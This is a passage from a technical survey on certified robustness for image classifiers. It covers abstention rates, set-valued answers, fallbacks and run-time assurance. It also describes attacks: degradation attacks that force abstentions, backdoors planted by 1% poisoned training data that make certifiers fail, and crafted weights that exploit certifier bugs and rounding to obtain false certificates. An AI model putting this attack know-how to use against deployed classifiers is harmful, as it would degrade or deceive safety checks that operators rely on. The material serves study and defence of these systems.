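BRONet, the strongest competitor from 2025, reached a VRA of 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet at 36/255.

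The ImageNet ranges are wide because those networks make many errors. Leino and Fredrikson's standard networks failed to certify 85% of their errors on CIFAR-100 and 77% on Tiny-ImageNet. If LipNeXt behaves similarly, a rough guess is that it abstains on about half of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255 and about two thirds at a radius of 1.

The two ImageNet rows describe different networks. Hu and colleagues trained each one for radii up to 1.5 times the radius they tested. Training for the larger radius reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 57.0% to 41.0%, so more protection means fewer correct answers even without the certification check.

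Randomised smoothing abstains less often than LipNeXt at large radii. The fixed-noise classifier in Sun and colleagues' 2025 tests had a VRA of 52.4% on ImageNet at a radius of 1, so it abstained on at most 47.6% of images, well below the rough estimate for LipNeXt. However, smoothing takes thousands of runs of the network per image and allows a small chance of a false certificate.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's 2022 comparison had a verified robust accuracy (VRA) of 33% at this radius, so it could abstain on up to 67% of inputs.

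### Training for fewer abstentions

Training with ⊥ as an extra class has a large effect, and Leino and colleagues' attack results help explain why. They report accuracy under attack, the share of images that the model still labels correctly after their attack. The share that is both correctly labeled and robust is at most this accuracy and at least the VRA.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | VRA |
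|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Training with ⊥ | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |

With standard training, the system withholds every right answer. On 53.8% of the test images, the model's answer is right but the attack can change it, so no certifier could have passed those images. On another 31.9%, the right answer survives the attack, but the certifier can't prove it robust. Training with ⊥ reduces these shares to 7.8% and 10.8%. It therefore moves the decision boundary away from many images and makes the remaining robustness easier to prove, but it lowers accuracy by 8.7 points.

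Since ⊥ is never the correct label in training, the network is never rewarded for abstaining, even on a hard image. In the two-part loss that worked best, the second part penalizes abstention without using the true label. It can therefore lower the abstention rate by causing the system to certify wrong labels for images on which it would otherwise abstain. A developer who tunes the weight on this part should track b as well as the abstention rate.

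Larger networks certify more right answers on ImageNet but do not necessarily abstain less. Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 features and tested it on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. Accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and VRA, the share of images both classified correctly and certified, rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Because accuracy rose more than VRA, the share of images classified correctly but withheld also rose, from 17.6% to 21.7%. On HIGGS, the certified share stayed near 82.5% when Murray widened the network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer.

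A larger network can have a lower VRA if it has too few training images. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its VRA at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. They added training images made by a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise. The larger network's VRA then rose to 54.9% and its accuracy to 88.2%, and its range of possible abstention rates fell from 41.7–56.7% to 33.3–45.1%.

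Diffusion models can also improve randomised smoothing by cleaning each noisy copy before the classifier sees it. However, the diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly and can turn a copy into an image unlike those in the classifier's training set. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise that causes the most damaging mistakes and train the classifier further on the results, leaving the diffusion model unchanged. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

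### Answering with a set of labels

Some abstentions are unnecessary because the user doesn't need a single label. If a satellite photograph shows a highway crossing farmland, an attacker who switches the answer from "highway" to "annual crop" does little harm. Leino and Fredrikson let the system return both labels if it can prove that no small change to the photograph would produce a third label.

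The model is *top-k robust* at x if Fᵏ(x), the set of the k labels with the highest scores at x, stays the same for every input within ε of x. The order inside the set may change. A system with *relaxed top-K robustness* answers if the model is top-k robust for at least one k from 1 to K, and abstains otherwise.

For a given k, the check requires every label in the set to lead every label outside it by more than ε times the pair's margin bound. Suppose the sign reader scores an image 4.0 for "stop", 3.5 for "speed limit 50" and 1.0 for "yield". With a margin bound of 5 and ε = 0.25, a lead can shrink by at most 1.25. "Stop" leads by only 0.5, so the ordinary check fails. Both leading labels are at least 2.5 ahead of "yield", so the system can answer "stop or speed limit 50". This answer would not help a car, because it has to choose between the two.

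Passing for one k does not imply passing for a larger one. If the top three labels score 4.0, 2.5 and 2.4, the first label, "stop", passes alone, but the top two fail as a set because the second leads the third by only 0.1. The system therefore tries every k up to K.

If two inputs x and x′ within ε of each other both get answers, one answer set contains the other. Suppose the system returns the top k labels at x. The proof at x guarantees that the same labels are the top k at x′. The answer at x′ is also a set of top labels, and given two such sets at the same input, one must contain the other. An attacker can therefore change how specific the answer is, but can't replace it with an incompatible one.

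The developer can also restrict which labels may appear together. In *affinity robustness*, the system may return a set of labels only if a single permitted group contains them all. Leino and Fredrikson trained networks for both relaxed guarantees, adapting the ⊥ score to each.

| Data | Guarantee | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | One label | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Up to three labels | 7.3% |
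| EuroSAT | Permitted groups with highways and rivers | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | The same, also allowing the two crop classes together | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | One label | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Up to five labels | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Groups of five related classes | 59.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One label | 63.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Up to five labels | 44.7% |

Most of the gain comes from less specific answers. When allowed up to three labels on EuroSAT, the system answers 92.7% of images, and about 80% of those answers include a guarantee for a single label. Roughly 74% of all images therefore get a single-label guarantee, slightly fewer than the 79.6% that the ordinary system answers. VRA rises from 74.9% to 90.8%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the second counts an answer as right if the true label is anywhere in the largest certified set.

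On CIFAR-100, 22% of the certified answers mixed labels from different groups of related classes, and such answers may be of little use. Requiring all the labels in an answer to come from one group raised the abstention rate only from 56.2% to 59.9%. Specifying permitted groups therefore seems better when the developer knows in advance which confusions are harmless.

### Which inputs go unanswered

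Abstention rates can differ widely between classes. Leino and Fredrikson's ordinary EuroSAT network, which returns a single label, abstained on 39% of highway images, almost twice its overall rate. Their network that may return up to three labels certified 72% of those images, often pairing "highway" with a crop or "residential buildings". The single-label requirement therefore caused most of the excess abstentions, because many highway images also show something else.

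Randomised smoothing also works better for some classes than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) tested it on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes of 0.5 and found high certified error for cats and dogs but relatively low error for cars and ships. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that the accuracy gap between classes widens as the noise increases, so adding noise to certify a larger radius may make accuracy less even across classes. Certified error combines wrong answers with failed certificates, so these results are weaker evidence about abstention than the EuroSAT figures.

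Training can be designed to improve the worst class's certified accuracy. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) derives a limit on that class's error from the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others, and adds a training penalty on the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

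Because abstention rates differ between classes, the overall rate also depends on the mix of inputs in use. An operator who used the ordinary EuroSAT network mainly to monitor roads would need a fallback for nearly 40% of images, rather than the 20% expected from the test set. To anticipate this, the developer can report all four groups for each class and weight them by the expected mix of inputs.

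## Can an attacker force the system to abstain?

An attacker can make the system abstain far more often than it does on unaltered test inputs. A change of size ε cannot replace one certified answer with another, but it can move an input close enough to a decision boundary that certification fails. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, showed experimentally that these *degradation attacks* work against the leading certified defences of the time. An attacker who can influence training can do more damage by planting a backdoor that makes certification fail on demand.

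### How a small change makes the check fail

In the redness example, the threshold is 0.5 and the system checks each input at ε = 0.1. A stop sign at 0.65 passes, because the model answers "stop" for every value from 0.55 to 0.75. If an attacker lowers the redness to 0.55, the model still answers "stop", but the check now covers values down to 0.45, and the model answers "other" for those below 0.5. The certifier has to fail this input, so the system abstains. A more precise certifier would not help, because the model is not locally robust at 0.55.

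The abstention is still unnecessary in one sense. Suppose real stop signs always have a redness of at least 0.62 and all other signs have at most 0.38. If an attacker can shift redness by at most 0.1, an image at 0.55 must have started as a stop sign, so "stop" would be the right answer. The check fails because it covers every value within 0.1, including 0.47, which no real sign has. Leino and colleagues conclude that any defence based on checking local robustness is inherently over-cautious, even with a complete certifier. A check that covered only natural images would avoid the problem, but nobody has a formal description of natural images.

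### The 2ε condition

With a complete certifier that checks for local robustness at radius ε, an input keeps its answer under every change of size up to ε if and only if the model is locally robust at that input at radius 2ε.

Suppose first that the model is locally robust at x with radius 2ε, and an attacker moves x to x′, at most ε away. By the triangle inequality, every input within ε of x′ is within 2ε of x, so the model gives it the label F(x). The model is therefore locally robust at x′ with radius ε, and a complete certifier certifies x′.

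If the model is not locally robust at x for radius 2ε, some input z within 2ε of x gets a different label. An attacker can submit the midpoint of x and z, which is at most ε from each. The check at the midpoint has to cover both x and z, and they have different labels, so no sound certifier can pass it and the system abstains.

In the redness example, the system abstains on unaltered inputs with redness from 0.4 to 0.6. An attacker can also force it to abstain on inputs from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7, which doubles the width of the abstention range. The number of additional abstentions depends on how many natural inputs lie in the two added ranges.

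The same reasoning works when the two radii differ. If the system checks at radius r and the attacker can make changes of size a, the model must be locally robust at r + a for the input to keep its answer. To withstand changes of size ε, a system that checks at ε/2 therefore needs robustness at 1.5ε, while one that checks at ε needs 2ε. In the example, a check at 0.05 protects the answer for every stop sign from 0.65 upwards, and a check at 0.1 only for those from 0.7. The smaller check keeps more answers available under attack, but its guarantee is weaker.

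### A guaranteed floor on availability

An incomplete certifier may fail an altered input even if the model is locally robust at 2ε around the original. With the Lipschitz check, however, the developer can calculate before release how many answers will survive. Suppose label j has the highest score at x and leads every other label i by more than 2εLᵢⱼ, where Lᵢⱼ is the margin bound. A change of size up to ε shrinks that lead by at most εLᵢⱼ, so

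fⱼ(x′) − fᵢ(x′) ≥ fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) − εLᵢⱼ > εLᵢⱼ.

This is the condition for x′ to pass at ε. Every input that passes at 2ε therefore still passes at ε, with the same label, after any change of size up to ε. Availability under attack is at least the share of inputs that pass at 2ε, and the share of correct certified answers is at least the VRA at 2ε.

In the earlier sign example, "stop" leads by 1.5, the margin bound is 5 and the certified radius is 0.3. At ε = 0.25, the image passes certification as long as the lead stays above 1.25. To force an abstention, the attacker has to reduce the lead from 1.5 to 1.25, which takes a change of at least 0.05. The image would need a lead of more than 2.5 to be guaranteed to pass after any change up to 0.25.

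To force an abstention, an attacker generally has to move an image by at least its certified radius minus ε. An attacker who can see the radii can therefore pick the images that are easiest to push into abstention. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can be used to guide attacks, and this is one way to do it.

The LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 show how large the effect could be for a strong network. Its VRA is 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Without an attack, a system that checks at 36/255 abstains on 11.0–18.3% of images. If an attacker can change every image by up to 36/255, the system abstains on at most 31.4%, and at least 68.6% of images still get correct certified answers. If the attacker can change every image by up to 72/255, at least 55.8% still do. The real losses may be smaller, because the scores may change more slowly than the bound allows.

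Some other certifiers give a similar lower bound on availability. Interval arithmetic never gives looser bounds for a box that lies inside a larger one, so if an input passes at 2ε in the ℓ∞ norm, every input within ε of it passes at ε. With randomised smoothing, changing the input by a distance d reduces the true radius by at most d, although sampling error can make a borderline input fail. A certifier that chooses its linear bounds by a rule of thumb, or that has a time limit, may pass an input at 2ε but fail a neighbour at ε. For those certifiers, the developer has to estimate availability by running attacks, and a stronger attack may later lower the estimate.

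The floor also depends on the limits assumed for the attacker. It does not cover an attacker who tapes over a sign, or one who writes inputs from scratch and so has no natural input to stay close to.

### Backdoors that make certification fail

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a network and later sets off with a chosen mark on the input, called a trigger. Backdoors usually cause a wrong label, but Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz built backdoors that make the certifier fail instead (*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, 2021). They later published the work as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023).

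One kind of attacker controls the training process, as a supplier selling finished models to a car maker might. Another can only add examples to the training data, which is easier when the developer collects data from users or the web. Both want the network to show its usual accuracy and share of certified inputs in testing, but to fail certification on inputs containing the attacker's trigger.

The trigger in the experiments was a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of the image. The patch changes those pixels by far more than ε, so the floor from the 2ε condition does not apply. Networks without a backdoor had almost the same accuracy and certified share on images with the patch as on ordinary images.

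Lorenz and colleagues poisoned the training data by adding 1% of images with the patch and random labels. Because the labels follow no pattern, the network learns to score no label clearly above the others when the patch is present, and certifiers need a clear gap between the top score and the rest. The table gives the percentage of test images certified in two datasets, handwritten digits from MNIST and German traffic signs in 43 classes. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.02 for the digits and 0.005 for the signs.

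| Data and training method | Clean network, ordinary images | Poisoned network, ordinary images | Poisoned network, images with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 87.5 | 86.6 | 15.6 |
| Digits, against attacks | 92.1 | 91.5 | 15.7 |
| Digits, for certification | 97.3 | 97.2 | 33.8 |
| Signs, standard | 46.7 | 38.4 | 13.1 |
| Signs, against attacks | 62.5 | 56.4 | 17.5 |
| Signs, for certification | 83.2 | 82.2 | 40.8 |

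On digits, the poisoning changed the ordinary test results by less than one point. On signs, it reduced accuracy on ordinary signs by about one point and the certified share by up to eight points. A developer would notice the drop in the certified share only by comparing the network with one trained on clean data.

A separate test on digits varied the amount of poisoned data. Adding 0.5% reduced the certified share of images with the patch from 88.3% to 8.9%, and adding 1% reduced it to 3.5%, a fall of about 85 points. The paper's abstract attributes a fall of 95 points, the largest in the paper, to 1% poisoned data, but that figure comes from a test in which the attacker controlled training. At a radius of 0.05, the network with that fall certified 94.1% of ordinary digits and none with the patch. The networks in that test labelled 98.6% of the digits with the patch correctly, but the system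 would have withheld all those correct answers.

Poisoning had a different effect on the digit networks trained for certification at larger radii. At a radius of 0.05, the certifier still passed 93.6% of the digits with the patch, but the five networks trained this way averaged only 8.8% accuracy on such digits, so most of those certified answers were wrong. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this training rewards a wide lead over other labels so strongly that the network commits to an arbitrary one. The certificates were still valid because nearby inputs got the same label. This is worse than a surge in abstentions because the operator would see a normal abstention rate while the system gave wrong answers.

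Three existing defences against backdoors did not solve the problem. *Fine-pruning* removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then retrains the network. After it removed 75% of the neurons in one layer, the share of digits with the patch that were certified rose from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary digits. Neural Cleanse and trojan network detection did not detect the backdoor, because they look for signs that a trigger pushes inputs towards one particular label and this backdoor has no target label.

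These experiments used small networks and certifiers based on bound propagation. On a larger network for traffic signs, poisoning reduced the share of inputs certified at radius 0.003 from 50% to 32%, a much smaller fall than on the small networks. Lorenz and colleagues expect similar backdoors to work against other certifiers, including randomised smoothing, but did not test them. The Lipschitz check also depends on the top score being clearly ahead of the others, so it may be vulnerable too.

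### What forced abstentions cost

Lorenz and colleagues give two equations for the effect on the whole system. Let a be the abstention rate. If the fallback produces an answer of its own, the system's average utility, such as its accuracy, is

u_total = (1 − a)u_model + a·u_fallback.

If the fallback uses extra resources, the average cost per input is

c_total = c_model + a·c_fallback.

The model's cost appears in full because the system always runs the model first.

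Forced abstentions add the most processing time when a person reviews them. A model takes milliseconds and a person takes at least seconds, so suppose a review takes 1,000 times as long as a model call. At an abstention rate of 5%, the average input takes the time of 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 51 model calls, and human review accounts for 98% of that time. If an attack raises the rate to 90%, the average input takes the time of 901 model calls, almost 18 times as long as before.

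The delay can last much longer than the attack. Suppose the system receives 10,000 inputs a day and usually abstains on 500, and its reviewers can handle 600 cases a day. If an attack raises the abstention rate to 90% for one day, 9,000 cases arrive and 8,400 remain unreviewed. When abstentions return to 500 a day, the reviewers can clear only 100 cases of the backlog each day, so they need another 84 days to finish it.

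If the system falls back on a simpler model when it abstains, forced abstentions lower its accuracy. Suppose certified answers are 95% accurate and the fallback is 70% accurate. Raising the abstention rate from 5% to 90% then lowers the system's accuracy from 93.75% to 72.5%.

To use the first equation, the developer has to measure u_model on answered inputs and u_fallback on inputs that reach the fallback. Even without an attack, the inputs that reach the fallback tend to be harder, as they were on Fashion MNIST. An attack sends easy inputs there too. A human reviewer would probably find those easy, so the main harm is the number of extra inputs to review. If the fallback is another network, the attacker may be able to fool it with the same alteration, and u_fallback then has to be that network's accuracy under attack.

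### What each fallback gives up

When the model abstains, the system has to accept either a worse answer or a delay. A worse answer reduces *integrity*, which is how well the system does its task under attack, and a delay reduces *availability*. Lorenz and colleagues take both terms from computer security.

| Fallback | What it mainly gives up | What an attacker gains by forcing it |
|---|---|---|
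| Person | Availability | Long queues, or frequent interruptions |
| Slower exact check | Availability | Computing time spent on cases that may never pass |
| Simpler model or fixed rules | Integrity | Worse answers, and a second target |
| Safe stop or refusal | Availability | A service that stops on demand |

Mangal and colleagues list rejecting the input and flagging it for human involvement as the two obvious ways to handle a failed check. A person is usually unaffected by changes too faint to see, but involving one suits medical scans better than driving. Lorenz and colleagues describe a car that asks its driver to take over when it cannot certify a traffic sign. An attacker who had planted a backdoor could put a sticker that triggers it on the sign and make every car with the backdoor hand back control there.

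A slower exact check helps only if the first certifier was too imprecise. It cannot certify an input that a degradation attack has moved to a point where the model is not locally robust. An attacker could also look for inputs that keep the exact check running as long as possible. Mangal and Păsăreanu run a quick search for a counterexample before the exact check, which rejects many inputs that cannot be certified while using little compute.

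If the system falls back on a simpler model when certification fails, it can keep answering, but an attacker can force an abstention and then attack the simpler model. The original certificate does not cover the simpler model's answers, and even if that model is certified too, the combined system needs a new proof. If the system instead releases the original model's uncertified answers when it is busy, an attacker can remove the protection by overloading it. Fixed rules are harder to fool but usually less accurate. An attacker cannot change a constant answer, but it is rarely useful.

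A safe stop preserves integrity because the system releases no doubtful answer, but whether stopping is safe depends on the setting. An access system that refuses entry protects the building but locks out its staff, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard.

In another of Lorenz and colleagues' examples, an app store scans each app for malware and sends uncertified cases to human reviewers. An attacker could put the trigger into a code library that many apps use. Honest developers would then unknowingly flood the review queue, delaying their own updates, including security fixes.

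### Run-time assurance

Engineers of aircraft and other physical systems can use *run-time assurance* when they cannot fully verify a component. A monitor watches the system while it operates and hands control to a trusted backup when the main controller is about to cause harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn in May 2016, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

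The usual design, called *Simplex*, has a high-performance main controller, a simpler backup, a monitor and a switch. In a system that certifies each input, the classifier is the main controller, the certifier is the monitor and the fallback is the backup. The match is incomplete because the certifier checks whether an answer is stable, while the monitor in Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path. A car could receive a certified but wrong answer and drive into a junction, so it also needs a monitor of its surroundings.

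Run-time assurance also requires the monitor to act while the backup can still work. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that have not yet broken a rule from states that are safe. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but braking cannot prevent a crash. A car moving at speed v that can brake at a rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 15 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 22.5 metres, plus 1.5 metres if the system takes a tenth of a second to react. If the fallback is to stop before a junction, the system must therefore trigger braking 24 metres away unless it has a certified answer by then. Abstaining at 10 metres would be too late for the car to stop safely.

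A sound run-time assurance design guarantees safety whatever the main controller does. Similarly, a system that uses a certified classifier should stay safe even if the classifier abstains on every input. If a car meets this standard, an attacker can make it slow and annoying by forcing checks to fail, but cannot cause a crash that way.

The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. An *unlatched* design returns control as soon as the danger has passed, while a *latched* design waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed delay or a person's approval. If an attacker made every other video frame fail, an unlatched car might brake and release repeatedly. A latched car would avoid this, but a single altered frame could keep it in the fallback for a long time. Requiring several failed frames before switching to the fallback makes the attack harder, provided the car includes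 the extra delay when calculating its stopping distance.

False alarms can also make people reject the protection. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements as doing no harm, not interfering with the pilot and preventing collisions, in that order. They studied when pilots would pull up on their own, and designed the system to intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A degradation attack causes false alarms deliberately, so an attacker may benefit most if a frustrated operator disables the certifier and releases uncertified answers.

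Regulators and standards bodies have begun to build on this approach. Hobbs and colleagues describe ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. It allows several backups, each for a different hazard, such as hitting the ground or entering a no-fly zone. This creates a new problem, because the switch has to choose correctly when two hazards arise at once.

### Sizing a fallback for an attack

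Lorenz and colleagues advise designing the fallback to handle the system's full load, not just the occasional hard cases that appear in ordinary testing. They add that a guaranteed limit on how often an attacker can force abstentions would help. The share of inputs certified at 2ε provides such a limit for small changes made at run time.

If the system receives N inputs an hour and the worst abstention rate is a_max, the fallback needs capacity for N × a_max cases an hour. For the LipNeXt network with a check at 36/255 and an attacker limited to perturbations of that size, a_max is 31.4%. At 10,000 images an hour, the fallback would need to handle 3,140 cases, compared with at most 1,830 without an attack. The 31.4% comes from a test set, so the developer should add a margin for sampling error and for a different mix of classes in use. Training the network to certify more inputs at 2ε would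 lower a_max, but usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The developer should set a_max to 100% if an attacker can make larger changes or write inputs from scratch, or if the model or its training data came from a source the developer cannot vouch for. Sending every input to the fallback is practical when the fallback is a small model or a safe stop, but seldom when it is a team of reviewers. A developer who relies on reviewers needs a second fallback that withholds the answer or takes a safe action when the queue is full. Limiting how many reviews each user can trigger keeps one attacker from using up the team's time, but it would not have helped the app store, where the uncertified cases came from many honest developers.

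A sudden rise in abstentions can warn of an attack. If the system normally abstains on 5% of inputs, 1,000 independent inputs should produce about 50 abstentions, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 100 abstentions would be very unlikely by chance. An attack on a single class might barely change the total, so the operator should also track the rate for each predicted label and each source of inputs.

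## When is a certificate false?

A certifier gives a false certificate when it passes an input at which the model is not locally robust. The theorems above rule this out for one model with a sound certifier. A running system can still give false certificates if its developer chains several certified models together, the certifier's code has bugs, or the computer rounds its numbers.

### Chains of certified models

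A developer who wants fewer abstentions might use a *cascade*, which tries several certified models on each input in a fixed order. The cascade returns the first answer that passes its own model's check and treats that answer as certified.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that a cascade can give false certificates even if every certifier in it is sound. Two models are enough to show this in the redness example. Model A answers "stop" at a redness of 0.7 or above, and model B does so at 0.5 or above. Both answer "other" below their thresholds. The system tries A first and checks at ε = 0.1.

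- At 0.62, A answers "other" but fails its check, because it answers "stop" at 0.72. B answers "stop" on the whole range from 0.52 to 0.72, so the system returns "stop" as a certified answer.
- At 0.58, A answers "other" on the whole range from 0.48 to 0.68, so the system returns "other" as a certified answer and never runs B.

These inputs are only 0.04 apart, yet the system certifies conflicting answers for them. Each certificate is true of the model it came from, but neither proves that the same model would answer for a neighbouring input, so an attacker can change the answer by changing which model gives it. Mangal and Păsăreanu's proposed sequence of certifiers avoids this flaw because all its certifiers check the same model.

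Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 published cascades, each made of two to seven networks. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the share of correct, certified answers that the attack changed. All values are percentages except the radii.

| Data and radius | VRA of best single model | VRA claimed for cascade | Cascade's accuracy under attack | Certified answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
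| Digits, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 95.54 | 96.33 | 11.17 | 88.71 |
| Digits, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56.21 | 65.41 | 7.67 | 88.87 |
| Digits, ℓ2 1.58 | 43.96 | 74.50 | 35.81 | 51.95 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 58.15 | 10.47 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 51.65 | 58.65 | 56.68 | 3.41 |

In the first row, the cascade seemed to add less than one point to the best model's VRA. The attack cut the cascade's accuracy to 11%, compared with the 97% claimed in the paper's abstract. The best model alone would have kept at least 95.54%.

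In seven of the 15 cascades, accuracy under attack fell below the VRA of the cascade's best single model, so the cascade was certainly less robust than that model. The paper's introduction says this happened "almost always", which overstates its results. In the other eight cases the comparison is inconclusive, because a stronger attack might lower the cascade's accuracy further.

Mangal and colleagues propose a vote as a sound alternative. Each model has a share of the votes, and the system certifies the winning label only if

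certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

A model that passes its check keeps its label everywhere within ε, but one that fails might switch. In the worst case, all the failing models switch to the same rival label. If A and B each have half the votes, the system abstains at both 0.58 and 0.62 because one model fails its check at each.

Voting can also raise VRA. Suppose each of three models is correct and certified on 50 of 100 inputs, and 75 of the inputs are each covered by two models. The vote is then correct and certified on all 75. Mangal and colleagues found it hard to get such gains on real data, because the models have to be robust on different but overlapping sets of inputs.

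They also note that an attack cannot succeed through an earlier model that already gives the cascade's label at the original input. This suggests a simpler repair: release a later model's answer only if every earlier model gives the same label, whether or not it passes its check. An earlier model that agrees at the current input cannot certify a different label at a neighbouring input, because that certificate would also require the different label at the current input. In the redness example, the repaired cascade abstains at 0.62, where A and B disagree. It answers "stop" at 0.72, where both models say "stop" but only B passes its check.

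### Faults in a certifier's code

Even with a single model, a proof on paper covers only the algorithm, and the program may behave differently. Tobler and colleagues found three weaknesses in the program that Leino and colleagues published to train and certify GloRo Nets. Two were bugs, which they reported to the developers, and the third came from rounding.

One bug made the Lipschitz bound too low for networks with small weights. To estimate a layer's norm, the program repeatedly rescales a vector to length 1. It adds a small constant to the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. If the length is smaller than that constant, the rescaled vector is much too short, and the program underestimates how far the layer can stretch its input. In a toy network, it computed a margin bound of 1.887 × 10⁻⁵ when the true rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵.

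A dishonest supplier could make this error much larger. Tobler and colleagues took a digit network that had 98.45% accuracy and had not been trained for robustness. They rescaled the weights in two layers so that the changes cancelled out and the network's scores stayed the same. The GloRo program then reported a VRA of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, compared with 62.8% for Leino and colleagues' own network at the same radius. Tobler and colleagues built counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682.

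The other bug affected inputs for which every label has the same score. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so no certifier should pass it at any radius. To compute the score for ⊥, the program should have excluded only the top label and found the highest-scoring label among the rest, but it excluded every label that tied for the top score. When all the labels tied, none remained, so ⊥ could not score highest and the program certified the input at every radius. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs for digit, clothing and CIFAR-10 networks.

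The rounding weakness appears in networks whose weights are close to the smallest numbers the computer can store. The program rounds the products of these weights to zero. It then computes a margin bound of 0, which implies that the scores never change, so it certifies every input at every radius.

These weaknesses would have made little difference to an honest developer. On the three networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally, the shares of inputs certified by the GloRo program and by their verified program differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The risk is greater for a developer who downloads a network and runs a standard certifier to check the supplier's claims, because the supplier can choose weights that exploit the certifier.

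### Why power iteration gives an unsafe bound

Even without the bugs, the GloRo program would not have been sound, because it estimated each layer's norm, the largest factor by which the layer stretches any vector, by *power iteration*. This method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the layer's matrix M and then by its transpose Mᵀ, which turns the vector towards the direction that M stretches most. The program then measured how much M stretched the resulting vector.

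Each estimate is the stretch of one particular vector, so it can't exceed the norm, which is the largest stretch of any vector. The estimates therefore approach the norm from below, and a program that stops after a finite number of steps usually returns a slightly low estimate, which makes the certified radius too large.

*Gram iteration* approaches the spectral norm of a matrix M from above. It updates the matrix instead of a vector, replacing M with MᵀM at each step, which squares the spectral norm. After the last step, it computes the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then takes one square root for each step to undo the squaring, which gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix.

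Suppose M stretches vectors by a factor of 3 horizontally and leaves them unchanged vertically, so its norm is 3. The table shows both methods, with power iteration starting from the vector (1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but only Gram iteration, in the right-hand column, is safe to use at every step. Stopping it early makes the system abstain more often than necessary, whereas stopping power iteration early may make the system certify an input that is not robust. Power iteration can also fail completely. If it started from the vertical vector (0, 1), it would return 1 however many steps it took.

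### Rounding in the certifier

Computers usually store numbers in *floating-point* formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. A certifier that rounds at each step may compute a radius slightly larger than the true one and wrongly certify the inputs that lie between the two radii.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched this shell for inputs with a different label. They began with linear classifiers, whose decision boundary is flat. A simple formula gives the exact distance to that boundary, so no attack within the certified radius should succeed.

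| Classifier | Certification method | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | over 50% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of digits | Exact formula | up to 23.24% |
| Digit network with 100 hidden neurons | Exact solver | 15.83% |
| Two-digit network with one hidden neuron | β-CROWN | 2.6% |
| Digit classifiers | Randomised smoothing | up to 21.11% |

In these tests, Jin and colleagues measured the size of the attacker's change with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can round the size down. When they required the true size to be within the radius, the attack's success rate fell to about 5% on random linear classifiers and at most 0.16% on pairs of digits. They did not apply this stricter test to the neural networks.

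For the networks tested with the exact solver and β-CROWN, Jin and colleagues first found a nearby image with a different label, then ran the certifier at exactly that distance. At a fixed ε, a small rounding error matters only for inputs whose distance to the boundary is almost exactly ε, so the 15.83% does not mean that about one image in six is unsafe at a radius a developer would choose. To change the model's answer through such an error, an attacker would also need an original image that lies almost exactly on the boundary.

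Rounding errors can be large, however. They grow with the number of input values and the size of the numbers, and Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius therefore does not guarantee correct certificates. Jin and colleagues show that attacks can still succeed after subtracting 0.1.

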